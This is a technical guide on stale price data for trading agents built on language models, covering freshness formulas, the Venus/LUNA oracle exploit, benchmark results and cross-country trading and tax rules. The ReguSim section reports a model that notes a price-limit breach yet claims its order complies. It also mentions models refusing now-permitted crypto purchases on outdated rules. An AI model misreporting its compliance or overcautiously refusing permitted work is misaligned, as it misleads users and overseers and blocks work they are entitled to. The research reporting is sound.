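Much of this may change soon, because in June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal two neighbouring rules. One of them requires exchanges to prevent *crossed* quotes, where the best bid is higher than the best ask. If the repeal goes through, the displays that Rule 603 requires could show crossed quotes to investors, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary. At present, a bid above the ask is a useful sign that one of the two is stale. After a repeal, some crossed quotes would be real, so an agent that uses this test would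 raise more false alarms. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that more proposals could come in early 2027.

A single plan with new policies is also due to replace the CTA and UTP plans on April 1, 2027, according to DataCT's *New Agreements Required for Tape A, B and C Market Data* (2026). The feeds will not change, but developers should reread the delay rules then.

### How to set a freshness limit

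How old a price can be and still be usable depends on how fast it moves. The usual measure of this is *annual volatility*, σ, the standard deviation of a share's percentage change over a year. To estimate it, the developer can take the standard deviation of the daily percentage changes over the past few months and multiply by √252, or about 15.9, because a year has about 252 trading days. A share whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 2.5% has an annual volatility of about 40%.

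A US trading day has 390 minutes, so a year has 252 × 390 = 98,280 trading minutes. If the changes in separate minutes are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance over t minutes is then σ² × t/98,280, and the typical change is the square root of that:

typical change = σ√(t/98,280)

At σ = 40%, this gives:

| Age of the price | Typical change | On a $10,000 order |
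|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.13% | $13 |
| 15 minutes | 0.49% | $49 |
| One trading day | 2.5% | $252 |

The typical error grows with the square root of a price's age, so a price that is four times as old is only twice as far off. The 31-minute-old price in the first example would typically be wrong by 0.71%, or $71 on the same order. "Typical" here means one standard deviation, so if the changes follow a bell curve, about a third will be larger.

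To get a freshness limit, choose the largest typical error e that is acceptable and solve for t:

t = 98,280 × (e/σ)²

| Annual volatility | e = 0.1% | e = 0.5% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 minutes | 61 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 40% | 37 seconds | 15 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 15 minutes |

A single age limit for all shares is therefore a poor choice. A 15-minute-old price that meets a 0.5% tolerance for a share with 40% volatility is about four times older than the limit for a share with 80% volatility. Dividing the limits in the table by four keeps the error within e about 95% of the time, rather than two-thirds of the time.

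**Comparing the limit with the spread.** The spread helps decide how large an error matters, since a customer who buys and later sells pays it anyway. In the Ford example, the bid was $12.48 and the ask $12.50, a spread of 0.16%. At 40% volatility, the typical change reaches 0.16% after about a minute and a half. Fresher data would gain the user little if the price is newer than that. After 15 minutes, the typical change is three times the spread.

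This comparison stops being useful for the most heavily traded shares. If the spread is 0.01%, the same calculation gives an age limit of about 0.4 seconds. A language model usually takes longer than that to decide what to do, so the agent usually cannot keep its error inside the spread. The developer has to choose a tolerance that the user would accept, such as 0.1%, and use a limit order to cap the price if the market moves further.

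How old a price may be also depends on what it is used for. An error of 1% hardly matters in a reply to "How are my shares doing?", so a price from an hour ago is fine if the agent says when it dates from. The same price could be too old for a $10,000 order.

### Where the formula fails

The formula describes ordinary minutes, and the largest losses tend to come from other ones.

At 40% volatility, the typical change takes about 16 trading days to reach 10%, but a share can fall that far within seconds of a profit warning. The assumption that minutes are independent and similar fails around news, because volatility rises sharply and often stays high for a while. A limit based on the past few months will then be too long. Developers can shorten it around scheduled results, but they can't do so ahead of unscheduled news.

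**Overnight gaps.** A price from 3:59 p.m. is two trading minutes old at 9:31 the next morning, so the formula gives a typical change of only 0.18%, even though 17 and a half hours of news may have arrived and companies often publish results outside trading hours. An extra rule avoids this problem: no price from before the last close may support an order after the next opening. Trading hours are also getting longer, so a fixed count of 390 minutes a day will become less suitable for some trades. The exchange 24X, for example, planned to start an overnight session in the second half of 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *Market data*.

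**Trading halts.** When an exchange halts trading in a share, the last price before the halt remains the latest available. An agent that requests the latest price correctly receives this one, but may conclude that nothing has happened. Trading can resume at a very different price. The agent should check the share's trading status separately, because the price alone doesn't reveal a halt.

**Thinly traded shares.** Suppose a thinly traded share last traded at $20.00 at 10:05 a.m., and at 2:30 p.m. the bid is $18.90 and the ask is $19.30. A data service may return all three prices with a single time of 2:30, which is correct for the quote but more than four hours late for the trade. An agent that values a holding at $20.00 a share values it almost 6% above the bid, the price at which it could sell. Each price needs its own observation time, and when the last trade lies outside the current bid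 and ask, the agent should use the quote. The formula can also understate the risk here, because a share that rarely trades shows many days with no price change, which lowers its measured volatility.

### A frozen price: Venus and LUNA

In May 2022 Venus, a crypto-asset lending service that works like Moonwell, lost millions of dollars because its software kept using an old price for the crypto-asset LUNA, which was collapsing. The price came from a feed, run by the supplier Chainlink, that had stopped updating.

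According to Venus Protocol, the feed reached a minimum price at about 09:20 UTC on May 12 and froze at $0.107. LUNA kept falling, but Venus still accepted it at the frozen price. The team noticed the difference four hours later, when LUNA was worth about $0.01 and suspicious accounts were depositing large amounts of it. Venus paused the whole service at about 15:15 UTC, nearly six hours after the freeze. It estimated the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

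The first statement from Venus, which appears in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, shows how the scheme worked. Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA. At $0.107 each, these counted as more than $24 million of security. At $0.01 they were worth $2.3 million. The accounts borrowed about $13.5 million against them, nearly six times the market value of what they had put up, so they had no reason to repay. (The $11 million in the headline and the $13.5 million are early figures, and the $14.2 million comes from Venus's later count.)

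Venus used fixed rules and no language model, but an agent that trusts the latest value from its price tool can make the same mistake. The volatility formula would not have predicted a loss on this scale. Crypto-assets trade around the clock, so their year has 525,600 minutes. Even at an annual volatility of 200%, the typical change over four hours is about 4%, but LUNA fell by about 91%.

The formula also does not account for other people's choices. An ordinary stale price is about as likely to be too high as too low, so some of the errors cancel over many orders. But on Venus, anyone who could see both prices could deposit LUNA because the frozen price was too high. An outdated limit order has a milder version of this problem. If an agent leaves open an order to buy a share at $50, other traders will be most willing to sell to it after bad news has made the share worth less.

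A freshness limit of a few minutes would have caught a feed that had stopped. But according to AMBCrypto's *Chainlink*, Chainlink attributed the freeze to an automatic "minimum value circuit breaker". A feed with such a floor could instead keep publishing the minimum price with new timestamps, and those prices would pass an age check. Comparing the price with a second, independent source would catch both failures. Venus planned to use both tests. If the feed stopped responding for a set period, or its price differed too much from the market price, the system would alert the operators and switch to a backup feed. If there was no backup, it would pause only that market.

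A system that detects a stale price also has to stop acting on it in time. Blizz Finance, another lending service that used the LUNA feed, had a timelock, which delays changes to the service. It couldn't react quickly enough and lost about $8.3 million, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*. An agent has the same weakness if its age check only logs a warning while the order goes ahead.

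## Make the agent fetch again when its data have aged

A freshness limit protects the user only if the agent fetches a new figure once the old one passes the limit. The easiest design lets the model decide whether to fetch again, but tests suggest that many models decide badly.

### Why a model does not notice time passing

Each time a language model decides what to do next, it receives one long text, called its *context*, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which software runs a tool, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. Nothing in this loop later removes the output or marks it as expired.

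Suppose a user asks for Ford's price at 10:00 a.m. and the agent finds an ask of $12.50. At 2:00 p.m. the user comes back and types "OK, buy $200 of it". The model receives the morning's text with one new line at the end. If the messages carry no times, this is exactly the text it would have received had the user replied after five seconds, so even a perfect model couldn't tell the two cases apart. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) puts it this way: "The model observes tokens, not elapsed time." (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

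The agent needs a clock and has to use the time it shows when deciding whether to fetch again, because it can't rely on its own estimate of how long its work has taken. Models in that study gave durations four to seven times too long. A 2026 forum post, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, found an error of about fourfold in a coding agent running on the newer GPT-5.5.

### Do models choose to fetch again?

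Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues introduced a test called TicToc in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025), and later expanded the work and published it as *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026). In each test conversation, the user returns after a gap with a question that an earlier tool result could answer, and the agent must either reuse that result or call the tool again.

The expanded version has 76 scenarios, including a share's order book (its list of waiting buy and sell orders), crypto-asset prices, exchange rates, parcel tracking and airline baggage rules. It contains 1,864 conversations, each with three time gaps, for a total of 5,592 cases. The gaps depend on how fast the information changes. For order books and crypto-asset prices, they average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For tax brackets, they average three minutes, three days and three months.

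People then judged whether the agent should call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored each model by its *normalised alignment rate*:

rate = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the model called + share of "reuse" cases in which it didn't)

A model that always calls gets 100% on the first share and 0% on the second, so its rate is 50%. A model that never calls or decides by coin toss also gets 50%. Averaging the two shares is important because the cases are unevenly split. In the first version, people preferred a new call in 1,147 cases and the old result in only 232, so a model that always called would have agreed with them 83% of the time without considering the gap.

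Without timestamps, the best of the 12 models in the first version scored just over 60%. Adding a timestamp to every message raised the best score to about 65%, and none of the 18 models in the expanded version exceeded that. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Timestamps helped the larger commercial models a little, but three small models (Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) scored worse with them.

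The timestamps led every model in the first version to call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. The models seem to have treated the timestamps as a general nudge to use tools. Longer conversations had a similar effect in the expanded version, even when the researchers compared time gaps of about the same length.

TicToc's score counts a needless fetch and a missed one equally, which is wrong for trading. A needless request for a quote costs less than a cent and adds a short wait, while trading on an old price can easily cost tens of dollars on a large order. An agent that always fetched a new price would score 50% on TicToc, but it would be safer than one that scored 65% and sometimes traded on old prices. The human judgments behind the score are also an imperfect standard, because the judges didn't know whether the data had changed.

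Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models' decisions:

- **A reminder.** They told the models that the environment might be dynamic and to be aware of the time elapsed. This had little or no effect.
- **Worked examples.** They described cases from other fields, such as a ski resort's snow report that is still good after a few minutes but not after several hours. This helped o3 and o4-mini substantially and most other models hardly at all.
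- **Longer reasoning.** Qwen3-8B did essentially no better when it reasoned at length before deciding.
- **Stating the gap.** They wrote "2 minutes passed" next to the timestamp, so the model had no subtraction to do. Most models didn't improve, and the rest gained at most 1–4%.
- **Further training.** They trained five small models on pairs of responses so that each would favour the one people preferred. This brought large gains on 26 scenarios that the training had left out, including the stock order book.

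Training therefore seems to work, but it has to be repeated for each new model, and a developer using a commercial model often can't train it. The failure of "2 minutes passed" is more surprising. It suggests that the models struggle less with the arithmetic than with deciding whether two minutes matter for this kind of data.

### Models that know the time and ignore it

Most of the models in TicToc are now old, but a more recent test found a related weakness. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gave five models a record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6. The user returns weeks after that date and asks how to plan the evening. A good answer treats the check-up as past and doesn't tell the user to fast for it.

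Four of the models checked a clock tool in 105 of 112 such conversations. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, never did. But 42 of the 92 classifiable answers that followed a clock check still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of 346 responses across several versions of the test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare.

The models differed widely. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. Newer versions don't always do better, though. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the expiry and the exact content of what tools return, and four successive GPT versions completed 23%, 71%, 49% and 75% of its tasks. A developer should therefore test for this mistake again whenever the model changes.

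Su and colleagues also varied how the models learned the date:

| What the model received | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The result of a clock check | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A statement that the appointment's date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

In the last row, software had already compared the two dates. Telling the model "the date has passed" settles the question, whereas stating the gap, as in TicToc's "2 minutes passed", still leaves the model to decide whether the data are usable, and it barely helped there. By analogy, a developer should tell the model "this price has expired" rather than give it two times to compare. The analogy is untested because the study concerned appointments. The study also did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

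As a side effect, about half of the answers that followed the statement used wording associated with a completed event, although the record didn't show whether the user had attended. A trading agent told that an order's deadline has passed might likewise assume that the order was executed, so the software should also report the order's actual status.

### Prices read in the wrong order

An agent can also mistake old values for current ones by misreading fresh data. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto-asset derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest, but several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes about the order. Reversing the lists fixed the immediate error.

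This happened in trials before the contest. Nof1 doesn't say which models were affected or how often. The contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, and newer versions have since replaced all of them.

Nof1 published a corrected prompt that lists ten bitcoin prices at three-minute intervals, rising from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. A model that read the list backwards would mistake the $256 rise for a fall and take a 27-minute-old price for the current one. An age check on the response wouldn't catch this, because the response is new.

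Developers can avoid the problem by timestamping every value, giving the latest price in a separate field (as Nof1's prompt does) and calculating changes in ordinary code. According to ForkLog, Nof1's founder, Zhang, has said that language models do not handle numerical time series well, which is another reason to do these calculations in code.

### Who should enforce the limit

The remedies differ mainly in who has to apply the freshness limit:

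| Remedy | Who applies the limit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps on messages | The model | The model sees the times and doesn't act on them |
| Instructions or examples | The model | Some models follow them and others don't |
| Further training | The model | It may not carry over to new kinds of data |
| A label such as "expired" | Software decides, the model responds | The model ignores the label |
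| An expiry time attached to the data | Whatever reads the data | The supplier's limit is too long for the purpose |
| Refusal of expired values | Software | The old price survives elsewhere in the conversation |

Researchers are still working on solutions within the model itself. *ChronoState* (2026), for example, feeds elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the prompt. But it studies this outside a full agent, and developers building trading agents today have simpler options in software.

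An expiry time is useful because it is attached to the data. *Data Facts* (Gao, Gorskikh et al., 2026) proposes that every dataset include the time of its last update and the number of seconds it remains valid. The agent subtracts the update time from the current time and rejects the data if the result exceeds that number. In the paper's example, a financial feed that updates every ten minutes has a limit of 600 seconds.

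The supplier's limit on data age reflects how often it updates the feed and doesn't account for how the agent will use the price. For a share with 40% annual volatility, the typical change over ten minutes is 0.4%, which is acceptable in a chat but well above a 0.1% tolerance for an order. The agent's software should apply the shorter of the supplier's limit and its own.

In Gao and colleagues' test, rejecting expired data cut the rate of wrong decisions from 37.6% to 8.8%. They state that the check caught 76.6% of stale data, but the counts they label as caught (312) and missed (44) give 88% (312 ÷ 356). They probably swapped the labels on the 312 and a third count, 144. If the 312 were fresh requests that the check rightly let through and the 144 were stale ones it caught, then it caught 144 of 188 stale requests (144 + 44), which is the stated 76.6%. The error rates also fit this reading,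 since 188 of 500 is 37.6% and 44 of 500 is 8.8%.

The test also gave identical results for limits of 60, 300 and 600 seconds. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to data that changed before they expired, but a limit ten times as long should miss more of those changes. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that checking expiry helps, but developers can't use it to decide how long the limit should be.

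The program that runs the agent's tools can record when each price was observed and how long it stays valid. Before calling the model again, the program replaces every expired price in the context with a note that the price has expired and must be fetched again. The model then can't reuse the old figure from the tool result, even if it never checks the time.

The refusal should count as an error. The tests of failed tools in the first section suggest that if a blank price is marked as a success, the agent may make up a price.

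The old price can also remain in the agent's own messages. If the agent told the user at 10:00 that "Ford is at $12.50", removing the tool result leaves that sentence in place, and the model can still calculate 16 shares from it. In a stronger design, the model passes only the ticker and the $200 to the software, which looks up a current price and does the division.

Fetching again doesn't always produce a newer price. On a Sunday, every request for a share price returns Friday's close, and an agent told only that the price has expired might keep fetching it. The software should report that the market is closed and give the price's date, so that the agent can answer the user's question or wait.

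### How to tell a stale answer from a wrong one

If an agent gives the wrong figure, the developer needs to know whether the data had aged or the agent had misunderstood the question. The developer can address aged data by refreshing more often, and a misunderstanding by improving the model, tool description or request. Most tests can't distinguish the two causes because the test data never change.

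Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, built a test that can. It simulates a company's software licences day by day and writes every change to a permanent log. From the log, a program works out the correct answer at two moments: when the agent answered, and when the data it used were last refreshed. If several pieces of data went into the answer, the oldest one sets the second moment. A wrong answer then falls into one of two groups:

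- If it was correct when the data were last refreshed, it is a *freshness error*.
- If it was wrong at both moments, it is a *reasoning error*.

The same method would work for prices if the developer keeps a price history. Suppose an agent reports Ford at $12.00 when the price is $12.50, and its stored copy dates from the previous close. If the history shows $12.00 at that close, the answer was stale. If it shows another price, the agent may have fetched the wrong instrument or misread the result.

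The researchers gave an agent 180 questions over stored copies of the company's data. Normally the system refreshed the copies on a schedule: daily for users' status and licence assignments, weekly for prices and every 30 days for contract terms. In the comparison, it made the copies once and never refreshed them. These are the numbers of freshness errors:

| | Copies first made 1 day earlier | Copies first made 28 days earlier |
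|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | 45 |

Turning off the refresh made no difference after one day, when even the daily copies were still within their schedule. After 28 days, it raised the number of stale answers from 4 to 45, a quarter of all the questions, and lowered overall accuracy from 65.0% to 36.7%.

The errors depended on how often the data changed as well as on their age. With the refresh off, all the copies were 29 days old, and prices caused 20 errors, users' status 15 and licence assignments 10. Contract terms caused none, because they rarely changed. With the refresh on, all four remaining errors came from prices, which changed fairly often but were refreshed only weekly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, and advise developers to measure how often data change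 and set refresh intervals accordingly.

They also found that counting reads of expired copies can miss stale data. Their system's count was zero whether the refresh was on or off. No copy had expired with the refresh on, but turning it off also disabled the expiry check, so expired copies went uncounted. A developer should record when each item was last refreshed instead of relying on a count of warnings.

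The test used one model and invented data about software licences, so its error rates don't measure how often a market agent would be wrong. The method of separating the errors should still apply to market agents. The finding about refresh intervals should too, because it follows from simple probability.

### How often to refresh a stored copy

Suppose a value changes at random moments, λ times a minute on average, and a data service refreshes its copy every T minutes. An agent that reads the copy at a random moment finds it somewhere between 0 and T minutes old, with every age equally likely. The chance that the value has not changed in the u minutes since the last refresh is e^(−λu). Averaging this over all ages from 0 to T gives (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), so

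chance that the copy is out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

For a value that changes once a minute on average:

| Refresh interval | Chance that a read is out of date |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% |
| 1 minute | 37% |
| 30 seconds | 21% |
| 10 seconds | 8% |
| 1.2 seconds | 1% |

Only the product λT matters, as in ChurnBench. When λT is small, the chance is close to λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves it. When λT is large, shortening the interval slightly hardly helps. Going from five minutes to four, for example, only reduces the chance from 80% to 75%.

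Fetching more often can't fix a delayed feed. If the source is D minutes behind and the value changes λ times a minute on average, the chance that the value is unchanged is multiplied by e^(−λD). With a 15-minute delay and one change a minute, that factor is about 0.0000003, so the copy is practically always out of date however often the service refreshes it.

The formula also assumes that people read at random moments. In practice they ask about a share when it is in the news, which is when its price is changing fastest, so the real risk is higher than the formula gives.

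**Where to get the rate of change.** The best source is the developer's own feed, because published rates are rough. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, built FreshCache-Bench, a set of 8,072 web search questions. They saved the pages that the searches found and visited them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after a week. From the changes they estimated a *half-life* for each type of question, the time after which there is a 50% chance that a page has changed. Dividing 0.693 by the half-life gives λ. The last column below follows from the half-lives:

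| Type of question | Half-life | Age at which 10% of pages have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless, such as history and definitions | 22 days | 3.3 days |
| Slow, such as company and policy facts | 16 days | 2.4 days |
| Medium, such as financial and news facts | 15 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Fast, such as live scores and prices | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| Real-time, such as traffic and weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | 5 seconds |

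The 22-day figure for history overstates how often the facts change, because the researchers counted any change in a page's main text, including cosmetic ones. A language model reviewed 396 changes and judged that only 34.3% would make a stored answer wrong. The study probably underestimates how often prices change, since many of the fastest-changing pages blocked the researchers' automated visits. It also covered web pages rather than market feeds, and its three-hour half-life is far too long for a live share price.

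A cache that saves money by reusing an answer when a new question resembles an old one can also return current data about the wrong thing. In one study's test of 20 deliberately difficult pairs, such as the prices of the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro, relying on a similarity score alone would have meant reusing the wrong answer every time. Checking that both questions named the same things prevented 15 of the 20 errors. A cache for financial data should therefore match exact security codes, because two classes of Alphabet's shares are even more alike than two iPhone models.

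**Prices and values that jump.** The refresh formula gives the chance that a value has changed, but not the size of the change. The quote for a busy share might change every second, so a copy refreshed every ten seconds is out of date about 90% of the time. But at 40% volatility, the typical change over ten seconds is only about 0.05%, or $5 on a $10,000 order. The volatility formula in the previous section is a better guide for prices like these.

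The refresh formula is more useful for values that stay the same and then jump, such as a central bank's interest rate, a company's latest filing or whether a share is halted. If a company makes one announcement a week on average and the agent refreshes its copy of them daily, the copy will lack the latest one about 7% of the time. One missed announcement can matter far more than a price that is ten seconds old, so the agent should check for new announcements before it trades, even if its copy hasn't expired.

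## Match the tool and the rules to the market and the country

Suppose a user in Germany asks an agent to buy $1,000 of a large US index fund. The broker will probably reject the order, even if the agent finds the right fund, gets a price that is two seconds old and calculates the right number of shares. Under EU law, ordinary investors can buy a fund only if its manager publishes a short document of key facts in a set format, and most US managers don't. This restriction doesn't apply to professional investors.

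### What "regulatory domain" can mean

The rules for a request depend on at least the asset class, the jurisdiction and the *client status*. Client status is the user's legal category, such as an ordinary (retail) customer, a professional investor or a company. Several jurisdictions can apply at once, because the user, the broker and the exchange can each be in a different country. The agent in the example got the asset class right but didn't check the jurisdiction or the client status.

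Lu and colleagues give every tool in FinToolBench a `regulatory_domain` label, which records an asset class or topic. The ten possible values are equity, bond, fund, forex (currencies), derivatives, macro, economic policy, sentiment trading, ESG (environmental, social and governance) and crypto. Despite its name, the label doesn't identify a country, even though 499 of the 760 tools come from AkShare, a library that mainly covers Chinese markets. A tool for Shanghai share prices and one for New York share prices would both be labelled "equity".

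FinToolBench tells the agent to work out the correct market and ticker format before it makes further calls, but its labels contain nothing the judge model can use to check this. A low domain mismatch rate therefore shows that an agent used share tools for questions about shares, but not that it had the right country or kind of customer.

### How a rule ends up in the wrong market

Industrial and Commercial Bank of China trades in both Shanghai and Hong Kong. The two shares represent the same company, but the exchanges have different trading rules. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, a simulated market for testing agents, use these simplified versions:

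| Setting | Short selling | Daily price limit | Resale on the day of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes | None | Yes |
| China (A-shares) | No | 10% up or down | No |
| Hong Kong | Yes | None | Yes |

An agent that buys the bank's shares in the morning can sell them that afternoon in Hong Kong, but in Shanghai it has to wait until the next day. A plan to sell the same day if the price falls therefore fails in Shanghai. Some rules also vary within mainland China. For example, Shanghai's STAR Market, a section for technology companies, has its own 20% limit on daily price moves.

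The same term can also mean different things. Luo and colleagues call the Chinese resale rule "T+1" because the buyer can sell one day after the trade. In the US, "T+1" usually means that *settlement*, the exchange of shares for money, happens one business day after the trade. An agent that confuses the two meanings could tell a US customer to wait a day before selling.

Settlement times vary by country. After a sale on Monday, the money normally arrives on Tuesday in the US and on Wednesday in London, which plans to move to one day in October 2027. An agent that applies the US rule in London will schedule a withdrawal a day too early. Differences in trading hours cause similar errors. The freshness formula used a trading day of 390 minutes, but London's has 510 and Hong Kong's has 330, excluding an hour's lunch break. At 12:30 in Hong Kong, the newest price is from noon, and an agent that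 doesn't know about the break may conclude that the feed has failed.

**A token that tracks a share.** Some crypto platforms sell tokens that follow the price of a company's shares. These tokens may trade at weekends, when the shares don't, so their price can drift away from the last share price. A tool for these tokens would probably be labelled "crypto", but legally the token may be a security, like the share, or a contract with the token's issuer. The agent has to find out which before it applies any rule about crypto-assets.

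Until October 8, 2025, retail customers in the UK could not buy exchange-traded notes linked to crypto-assets, but now they can. A model trained mostly on older text may still refuse a request to buy them, and the refusal will look prudent even though it relies on an outdated rule.

### "Can I sell at a loss and buy back tomorrow?"

Someone who asks whether they can sell a losing investment and buy it back probably wants to know whether the loss will reduce their tax. The trade itself is almost always possible. Investors can usually subtract losses from gains before they pay tax, so a person might sell to claim the loss and buy back to keep the investment. The US *wash-sale rule* stops people from creating artificial losses while they keep substantially the same position, as Ripon Advance's *Arrington proposes anti-abuse tax rules bill for digital assets* explains.

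Suppose the user bought 1,000 units at 5 each, sells them all at 3 and buys 1,000 back the next day at 3.10. The user paid 5,000, received 3,000 and then paid 3,100. The tax result depends on who the user is and what they sold:

| User and asset | Loss that counts now | Cost carried by the new holding |
|---|---|---|
| US taxpayer, shares | $0 | $5,100 |
| US taxpayer, crypto-assets | $2,000 | $3,100 |
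| UK taxpayer, shares | £100 | £5,000 |

For US shares, the loss doesn't count yet if the investor buys substantially identical shares within 30 days before or after the sale. The investor instead adds the $2,000 loss to the cost of the new shares, raising it from $3,100 to $5,100.

Under current law, the US wash-sale rule covers stock and securities, not crypto-assets. A person can sell a crypto-asset at a loss, buy it back immediately and still claim the deduction, according to Thomson Reuters' *How the PARITY Act would affect digital asset tax reporting requirements*. BDO's *Congress Working to Reform Tax Treatment of Digital Assets* warns that the position is less clear for certain derivatives.

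UK tax rules match the sale with shares the investor buys in the following 30 days, so the loss is only £100 (£3,000 − £3,100). The original cost of £5,000 stays with the shares the investor now holds.

If the user later sells everything at 3.10 and stays out, the losses add up to 2,000 in all three cases. The rules affect when the loss counts, which matters a lot to someone who wants to use it this year. A "yes" or "no" is therefore a poor answer unless it specifies the country and the asset.

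The tax rule depends on the taxpayer's country. A UK resident who sells Ford shares follows the UK rule, even though Ford trades in New York. A US citizen living in London must also follow the US rule, because the US taxes its citizens wherever they live. An agent that chooses the rule by the share's market will get both cases wrong. The effect of asset class also varies by country. It reverses the answer in the US, but the UK applies its 30-day matching rule to crypto-assets too.

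Before it answers, the agent needs several more facts:

- **Other purchases.** If the user bought more of the same shares ten days before the sale, the US rule can block the loss even without a later purchase. The UK rule looks only at the day of the sale and the 30 days after it.
- **The type of account.** A US investor who buys the shares back in a personal retirement account can lose the deduction for good. A UK investor who buys them back in an ISA, an account free of tax on interest and gains, generally keeps the loss.
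- **Client status.** Some professional US traders choose to pay tax on the yearly change in the value of their holdings. The wash-sale rule then doesn't apply to those holdings.
- **The tax year.** It ends on December 31 for most people in the US and on April 5 in the UK, so a sale in January may be too late for one user and in good time for another.

These are general rules for individuals, and an agent should take them from the tax authorities' current pages rather than from its memory.

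The wash-sale treatment of US crypto-assets may change. In September 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced the Digital Asset Tax Certainty Act, which would extend the wash-sale rule to traded crypto-assets (Cohn, 2026, *House committee advances digital asset, EFIN and gambling tax bills*). The committee voted 38–5, but by November 20 the House had not scheduled a full vote, and the bill would still have to pass the Senate (CoinLab, 2026, *Horsford*).

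An agent that searches the web for the rule could easily misread this. It might find *Congress is finally taxing crypto-assets* (Britton, 2026), whose title suggests that the change has happened, although the text says only that crypto-assets "may soon" have the same 30-day wait as shares. The agent has to distinguish a proposal from a law, and the date a law passes from the date it takes effect. The *Applying Existing Tax Anti-Abuse Rules to Digital Assets Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an earlier bill on the same subject, would apply to sales made after the bill was introduced. Under a law like that, a sale could lose its tax benefit months after the agent correctly said that it had one.

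### Models that cite a rule and break it

A model that looks up the right rule may still not follow it. In ReguSim, a model starts with $100,000 and makes 30 trading decisions over ten simulated days. The prompt states the market's rules. For each decision, the model gives its reasons and an order, which an ordinary program then accepts or rejects.

In one session under the Chinese rules, DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares whose price had risen from $102.30 to $118.10. It wrote that the 15.4% rise was "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell all 900 shares at $118.10 and stated that the order complied with every rule. The highest price the rules permitted was $112.53, so the program rejected the order. The order also broke the resale rule, because the model had bought 100 of the shares that day. The prompt didn't include that fact, so the test's design is partly to blame for the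 second breach.

Newer models also broke rules. On average, the program rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and the researchers counted those sessions as having no rejections. Claude Fable traded more than twice as often as Astra. The rejections include orders that failed for lack of cash or shares, which have little to do with the country's rules.

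Luo and colleagues also tested models as monitors that look for market manipulation, such as *spoofing*, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others. The models judged 900 marked trading records, half of which belonged to a manipulation pattern, and saw up to four neighbouring records on each side of each marked one. The researchers compared the models with hand-written rules and with *logistic regression*, a simple statistical method that learns a weight for each of 17 measurements of the same records.

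In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged records that belonged to a pattern, and *recall* is the share of pattern records that the system flagged. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The last row is calculated for a system that flags every record.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
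| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Flagging everything | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

(Each F1 score is an average over 45 groups of records, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.) Two of the four models scored below a system that flags every record. The best two only matched the hand-written rules, which cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time.

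Logistic regression learned from 900 labelled examples from the same generator as the test, while the language models saw no examples. Its large lead would probably shrink in a real market, because real manipulators don't follow a generator's templates. The hand-written rules may also have benefited, because the researchers who wrote them also designed the generator. The rules scored 51.8% on "pump and dump" schemes, in which a group buys together to push up a price and then sells, while Kimi K3 scored 71.4%.

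The models also relied on clues that had nothing to do with the trades. In another version of the test, the traders' names revealed their roles. Replacing these with neutral names lowered the F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were identical. A developer who tests an agent on data with names that reveal roles will overestimate its performance.

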